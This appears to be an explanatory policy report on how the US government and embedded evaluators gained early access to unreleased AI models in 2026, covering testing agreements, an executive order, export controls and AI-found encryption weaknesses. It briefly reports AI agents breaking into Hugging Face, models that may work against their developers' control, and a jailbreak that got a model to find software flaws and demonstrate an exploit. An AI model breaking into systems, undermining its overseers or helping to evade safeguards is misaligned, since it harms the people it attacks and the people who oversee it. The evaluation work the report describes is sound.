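A bad test result can delay a release even if the tester has no veto. The developer may choose to wait, or officials with other powers may intervene, as they did in 2026 when they made Anthropic suspend access to a model.

The separation between testers and buyers is also less clear than the table suggests, because evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests. Some could well come from agencies that already use the developer's models or hope to. Such an evaluator would learn about an unreleased model's abilities much as an official at a briefing would, and probably in more detail.

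### When a test is as private as a briefing

CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, with good reason, since a realistic test might involve secret government systems or details of weapons. But the results are likely to be classified too, and then neither CAISI nor the developer can publish them on its own authority. Legislators outside the few committees that handle such material would learn no more from a classified test than from a secret briefing. Executive Order 14409 already relies on a classified process to decide which models count as covered frontier models.

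The stated purpose of the agreements has also moved closer to that of a briefing. In 2024 NIST said they would advance safety research and find ways to reduce risk. In 2026 it added that they would help the government clearly understand AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". Research on reducing risk is more useful when other developers can read it, but CAISI has more reason to keep findings on how American companies compare with foreign ones to itself, because they are more useful to the government while other countries lack them. The 2026 announcement also no longer mentions working with the British institute.

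Testers may also see a model too late to learn what matters most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for a long time, and a model that works against its developers could already have done damage inside the company. A test of the model alone also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, or how staff respond to warning signs. The paper's main example is a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The break-in happened at a much earlier stage of development than a final test would cover.

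Apollo Research hoped to do this kind of work itself, so it had a stake in the argument. But Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports the argument, because the model's most concerning behaviours had appeared only during monitored use by staff. As a remedy, Apollo Research proposed placing evaluators inside the company, with access equivalent to an employee's.

### Private evaluators inside the laboratories

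Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such evaluators in late 2026, though on different terms. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

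METR's six-person team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Instead, evaluators read the material and share evidence and conclusions with the public.

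METR had already shown what an outsider can learn from internal documents when it read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

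The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the judgement was. An official at a briefing could be in the same position, because a developer can give an accurate summary that leaves out its own doubts.

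METR also carried out a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October, mostly before the employee-like access began. The team examined employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

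Readers can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up their own work. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

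The missing evidence leaves a wide range of possible answers. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other laboratories' models. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Other experts might therefore have read the same evidence differently.

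Cotra had warned about this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before METR published. Financial auditors check a company's figures against settled rules. There are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests largely on judgement, and Cotra argued that outsiders need the evidence to develop proper standards. Anthropic's reason for redacting has merit, because details that helped competitors move faster could increase the danger that METR was studying. But redacting also protects the company's commercial position, and readers can't tell from the published text how much each consideration mattered.

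OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave four organisations separate tasks:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
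- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

The publication terms between OpenAI and Apollo Research are more detailed than what NIST has announced about CAISI's agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's summary of them. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if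 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

The rule on conversations could matter a great deal because an engineer may tell an evaluator in five minutes about a problem that would take weeks to find in the training records, and a four-month project may not have time for that search. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep an employee's guess from being published as fact, but the rule also gives the company some control over which of its weaknesses the evaluators can describe. Officials who learn about a model in conversation with a developer's staff have the same problem when they later need to show a committee what they knew.

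Several critics thought OpenAI had promised more than the pilot offered. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but he thought it plausibly satisfied the White House accord and welcomed it as a voluntary step with credible partners. He was less convinced by Goodfire's role, which looked to him a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

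A more basic objection also applies to Anthropic's arrangement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

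Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its reports on Anthropic. Those reports count somewhat against the charge of closeness, because METR openly disagreed with how Anthropic had presented an important safety estimate. They do not weaken the point about authority. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic release the evidence or change its plans, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back. CAISI and AISI also depend on developers' willingness to supply the next model, although each belongs to a government that could pass a law if cooperation ended.

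A right to disclose redactions, like METR's, would also be useful in a government testing agreement. NIST has not announced a similar right for CAISI. With one, CAISI could tell Congress, without revealing any model's capabilities, how many of its evaluations it had withheld, whether the developer or the government had asked for secrecy, and whether its public conclusions depended on the missing results.

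## The US early-access scheme of 2026 and whether it amounts to licensing

CAISI's testing agreements let the US government examine unreleased models, but NIST has not announced any power for CAISI to hold one back. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which opened a second route to early access and gave the NSA the leading technical role. Participation is voluntary, but within four weeks of the order the government had used other powers to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI had limited its next release at the government's request. Critics called this de facto licensing, in which developers need official approval to release a model even though no law requires it.

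### The draft Trump declined to sign

By early May the White House was weighing several kinds of review, including a formal government review of new models, according to a New York Times report summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access but no power to block a release.

Officials then prepared a draft order, and the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a concern from parts of the industry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing,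 slow American developers and give China the lead. The licensing argument therefore began among people who wanted no review at all, three weeks before the first export controls. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, named Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the draft's opponents and OpenAI among its supporters.

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. The one important difference is that the leaked draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, provided for government access of up to 90 days, while the final order has 30. Both disclaim mandatory licensing in the same words. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but considered 90 days a real drawback, because companies that took part would ship later than those that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff for the work, and cited a recent three-month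 span in which developers had released six models. The shorter period reduces the delay for developers but gives testers a third of the time to do the same work.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the early-access scheme, in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House offices.

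Section 3(a) of the order requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Grammatically, that phrase refers to the threshold, and the order does not say who applies it to a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the clause as giving the NSA director the final decision. This probably makes little practical difference, because an official who sets a secret threshold largely decides which models meet it. Ropes & Gray also notes that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. The agencies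 may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) also requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners are due to receive it. Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and permitted use are to protect the model during that time.

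The 30-day period in the order ends when trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as ending at public release. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 September, to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government would have had the model for three months before the public, and the developer would still have complied with the order, which sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

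Section 3(b) also has the developer and the government "collaborate" to select trusted partners, the organisations that receive a covered model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements about them. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that the government's role in the selection, combined with a classified benchmark, would let officials pick winners and losers.

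Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't take away their powers under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's control over exports. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers. It also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials made the "voluntary" review compulsory in practice.

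The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release. It does not require the government to reach a verdict when the 30 days end, and it sets no penalty for not taking part.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and before any framework existed. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

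Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards.

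The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, producing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models and found that less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

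This account comes from the company that lost its product, and the government has not published its evidence. If the account is right, the directive removed two models because of an ability that attackers could already get elsewhere. Officials may have worried less about the particular flaws than about someone getting past the safeguards so soon after launch.

The government eased the controls in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June his department dropped its restrictions on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* called those restrictions a licence requirement.

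Anthropic had accepted conditions in return for the lifting of restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. On the same day, Anthropic publicly promised selected government partners early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security. It also offered staff and computing power for government tests.

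### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. In the last week of June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

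The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) put it more mildly in public, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials had only received a list. Altman's message to staff is the better guide to how the preview worked, since he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to employees.

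OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept useful tools from security teams and other customers. It called the preview the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

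CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the model's general release followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review made the model safer, or whether the changes concerned the model at all.

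A week after the release, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was taking over decisions about who received new models early. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own partner programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, but now needed approval for them. The White House again called participation voluntary. Quartz (2026) reported that a new clearinghouse programme called "Gold Eagle" was responsible for the decisions. The order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, and it has developers and the government choose partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had gone beyond the order in both the clearinghouse's role and the government's control over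 the choice of partners.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", but the administration would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*), and calls for its release soon followed.

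Axios reported that the White House had shared a draft with the companies and received their proposed changes, but that by September even the participants had little in writing and were essentially relying on memory. That may explain some of the vagueness in the published accounts. The table compares the order's text with what unnamed sources told Axios and with the accounts in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) and *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

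| | Text of the order | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Does it cover open-weight models? | It has no exemption for them | Not at present, though officials were considering it |
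| What does the developer submit? | A covered frontier model, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it | A model as close to launch-ready as possible, for up to 30 days before release |
| Who can use the model during review? | The framework must set rules on use, confidentiality and insider risk | Employees have limited access, and the model stays in a secure environment with detailed logs |
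| Must developers report incidents publicly? | It has no provision on this | It has no process for reporting incidents caused by unreleased models |

The order covers only cyber capabilities, but the reported definition's "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, for example. This difference matters for licensing because officials would have a wider choice of models to call in. Unless the framework defines its terms somewhere the sources did not see, a developer can't tell from the definition whether a new model is covered. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

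Excluding open-weight models limits the scheme considerably. According to Axios' sources, the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict such models after release, so a developer can avoid review by releasing a model with open weights. Chinese developers, some of which release strong open-weight models, are also outside the scheme. One source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

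Axios' wording of the limit on access, "employees would be limited from accessing models", could refer to the developer's employees or the government's. Nolan took it to mean that a company's staff could make only restricted use of their model while the government examined it. That would be a large concession, since developers use new models heavily in their own work, and it would address the risks of internal use that a late test misses. But the order calls for safeguards against insider risk when a developer hands over a model, so the limit could instead apply to government employees who might leak or steal it.

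### The reported rejections

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. It compared the practice to "a secret regulatory regime" and said that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". It also reported that the administration had asked developers to pause work that might help to break encryption, though it was unclear whether all of them had done so.

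VandeHei did not name the models, their developers or his sources, and gave no dates. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeated the report but noted that The Next Web had not verified it. Some of the report may not be new, since Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 could already count as "several" models that the administration had pulled back. But "rejected" suggests that officials refused a model outright, which happened in none of the known cases. VandeHei attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so it is unclear whether the NSA made these decisions or only advised on them.

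The intelligence agencies' public role was also growing. Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a federal Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei inferred that the NSA's hidden work on AI had almost certainly influenced the choice. He argued, plausibly, that no other federal agency had the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

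### The case for calling it licensing

The fullest version of the argument comes from the progressive think tank the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but contends that the steps together did. Critics on the right reached a similar view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The argument rests on three premises:

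1. A developer can't release a frontier model without the government's consent.
2. A developer that refuses to cooperate pays for it.
3. Developers know this and behave accordingly.

From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic did need the government's consent to let foreigners use its two models and, because it could not tell who was foreign, to let anyone use them. But this was formal control under export law, not de facto licensing, and it covered two named models that were already on sale. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording was accurate for a product under legal restriction, and it does not contradict the White House's later statement that OpenAI needed no permission for GPT-5.6.

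GPT-5.6 is the better test of whether the scheme amounts to licensing, because no legal restriction applied to it. The order supports the White House official's account, since nothing in it required OpenAI to wait. But according to Smillie, OpenAI announced that the government had given it a green light. Both accounts could be true if officials issued no legal permission but OpenAI chose not to launch widely until they were satisfied. In that case, the release did depend on the government's consent, because OpenAI treated it as necessary. Outsiders don't know how the government would have responded if OpenAI had launched to everyone on 26 June.

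The premise does not hold for all frontier models. Open-weight models need no consent. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports no restriction on its release. If VandeHei is right that some unreleased models were rejected outright, those rejections would be much stronger evidence of licensing than any of the documented cases.

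The Center for American Progress treats the controls on Anthropic as a punishment and an implicit threat to everyone else. The threat is credible, because with one letter the government took the company's best products away from all its customers for 18 days while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had not refused a review. It had worked with the US government and Britain's AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the directive followed a report of a jailbreak. The episode therefore shows that the government can seriously harm a developer even if it cooperates, but not that the government punishes developers for refusing to cooperate.

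Lutnick's letter of 30 June is better evidence. It made cooperation on future models one of Anthropic's commitments and warned that the restrictions could return if the company failed to keep them. Since that date, then, Anthropic has faced a stated penalty for refusing, whatever the order says about voluntary participation. No comparable letter to OpenAI or Google is public.

Export controls are also a limited threat because they restrict only foreign access. A developer that could verify its customers' nationality might keep selling to Americans. It would still lose its foreign customers, and its foreign staff could no longer use the model. Few frontier developers could easily accept those losses.

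The government has milder ways to penalize refusal. It can leave a company out of the group that receives other developers' models early, or object to the partners that a company proposes. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned in remarks to The Register that the order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use, not early access, but other developers could reasonably have concluded that refusing this administration is risky.

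Pressure from outside the government could also make a scheme hard to refuse, even if no official makes a threat. Ropes & Gray observed that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become a standard of care, so a company that stays out may damage its reputation as its competitors join. Some smaller developers feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models.

OpenAI accepted its limited preview two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of them. The timing supports that view, as does OpenAI's explanation that the preview was the strongest path to a broad release. OpenAI would be unlikely to say that if it believed it could launch broadly at once without consequences.

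But OpenAI was cooperating before Anthropic received its letter. It had reportedly supported the May draft, and its previews for officials began at about the same time. After the release, Altman told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". So OpenAI seems to have wanted some form of review, though not one in which officials approved each customer. The export controls may explain why it accepted those terms, but they can't explain why it was already talking to the government.

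Anthropic went further in its support. On the day it lost its models, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. It later called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. The company stood to benefit, since equal rules would bind its competitors and a government test could reassure customers. Its promises of 30 June are harder to interpret. Some continued nearly two years of voluntary work with government testers, but the company made them on the day the controls ended, when it could not easily have offered less.

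Evidence that companies wanted a review weakens the third premise, because a developer that submits willingly may not be acting out of fear. It doesn't affect the first premise. Drug companies, for example, may value the reassurance that official approval gives their customers, but they still can't sell a new medicine without it.

Even if all three premises hold, the American arrangement lacks much of what companies usually get from a licensing system, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic objected in June largely to these omissions. Thierer expected the scheme to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules, which at least stated publicly which developers had to report and what. The order could have supplied some of the missing rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the draft partly for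 that reason, arguing that without it officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The framework may now contain such rules, but outsiders can't check. Repealing the order would not end the government's power over releases, because the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export law that predates the order and could do so again.

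## Who knows what, and when

Before a developer briefs anyone about an unreleased model, all outsiders are about equally ignorant of it. The security agency, the civilian tester, the legislature, rival firms, allied governments and the public can study the same older models and published papers. A legislator who asks the agency what the new model can do will get a poor answer because the agency knows little itself, not because it is withholding anything.

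A briefing narrows the information gap between the developer and the agency, because the agency learns some facts that only the developer had. It also creates a gap between the agency and everyone else, including the legislature that oversees its officials. If nobody tells the legislature about the briefing, it doesn't know what to ask.

### The gaps between the parties

The developer still knows most about its own model, including the failed attempts, its staff's doubts and any results it left out of the briefing. But it may not know what its rivals have told the agency or what the agency has found out for itself. In encryption, the agency could know much that the developer doesn't. The NSA has been breaking codes for decades, so it could already know about a weakness that surprises a company's researchers, and it would have good reason not to tell them.

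An agency gains most when several developers brief it, because it can compare their results. If two companies independently report similar discoveries, a third can probably make them too, and the agency may be the only party able to notice the similarity.

A civilian tester such as CAISI knows what its own tests show. A rival firm lacks the details but can often guess them, since it trains similar models and may be close to the same result. Allied governments depend on what the agency shares, unless they have their own arrangements with developers, as Britain does through AISI. Legislators have to wait for the agency or the developer to tell them. The public usually learns last, from an announcement or a leak.

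### The encryption findings by date

These gaps opened over several months in the case of the 2026 encryption findings. Most secure communication on the internet begins with public-key encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. In RSA, for example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but an attacker has to recover the primes from the product. Someone who found a much faster method could read private messages and forge digital signatures. Post-quantum standards use different mathematics because a large quantum computer could solve the older problems.

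In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the federal move to post-quantum encryption. According to Matishak and Martin, agencies had until 2035 to finish, but had to convert encryption keys in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition.

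The private reports began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but they had not done so. VandeHei cites no named source and gives no exact dates.

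At the end of September, the NSA announced new measures for national security systems and presented them as protection against quantum computers. If VandeHei's dates are right, the agency already had a second reason to hurry, which it didn't mention in the title or opening of its announcement.

The NSA also asked the companies to pause their research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post with two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work came to a near standstill in November. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) adds that OpenAI also stopped in November. It dates the NSA's order to just before the public warning in December, which does not fit a pause that began in October. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that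 coordinated closely with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

By the end of November, rumours were spreading that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published its theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. It had already shown the attack to the government and a group of outside cryptographers.

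On 2 December the agencies issued their public warning. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they used, identify equipment they could not update, and move to the latest version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. It also told them to remove several older methods, some of which protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve until a system could move to the new standards.

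Outsiders could not tell from this list what the companies had found. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not describe the listed methods as broken or weakened, and had not approved any of them for national security systems. The instruction to remove them would therefore have made sense even without a new discovery.

Eight technology companies backed the warning the same day, after private briefings on the discoveries, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026), which quotes Axios. They were Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Oracle and the three developers. Customers who relied on Cloudflare for security learned only that there was a secret, not what it was, when its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal."

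In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published five days earlier. The companies confirmed that the government's warning had referred to these discoveries, which settled a question Matishak and Martin had left open.

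The companies wrote that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the government and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders can't check how prompt the reporting was, because the companies chose not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like an objection to one.

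OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. In a podcast the next day, he said the government was right to take on decisions like "who sees what when." By then, according to the Reuters story, the NSA was considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result, as well as security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. Experts told Reuters that clearances would probably shut foreign researchers out of the companies' work, even work they had written themselves. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

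The table shows what each party had probably learned before the warning and what it still lacked after the joint statement.

| Party | Before 2 December | Still missing after 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods | Whatever the NSA knew from its own code-breaking |
| NSA | Private reports from three companies, reportedly since the summer | Any results the companies had not reported |
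| CAISI | Reports from the same companies, according to VandeHei | Unclear, since nobody has published what it received |
| Other large technology firms | At least an outline, from private briefings | Possibly the methods and the dates |
| Britain | Unclear, although its National Cyber Security Centre issued similar advice by the evening of 2 December | Unclear |
| Congress | Unclear, since neither VandeHei nor the companies mention a briefing for it | At least the methods and dates, unless it had a secret briefing |
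| Public | Rumours and Anthropic's published attack | The affected algorithms, the methods, the dates and the terms of the pause |

CAISI's place in the table is odd because it is part of NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards. If VandeHei is right, CAISI had known about the danger for months when NIST made its only public statement. CAISI may not have told the office that writes the standards, or both offices may have known but been unable to say so publicly.

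### What the secrecy protected and what it cost

Secrecy protected methods that could have let an attacker skip much of the research and perhaps need only the computing power. The methods don't work against systems that have already moved to unaffected encryption, so every month of secrecy gave defenders who knew of the danger more time to move. Few cryptographers would have wanted the companies to publish a working attack on encryption that most of the internet still used.

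Secrecy also hid the search's success, and a rival that knows a weakness exists has more reason to spend computing power looking for it. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, but other developers could well find the weaknesses on their own. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI had found their weaknesses separately, within the same period and with general-purpose models.

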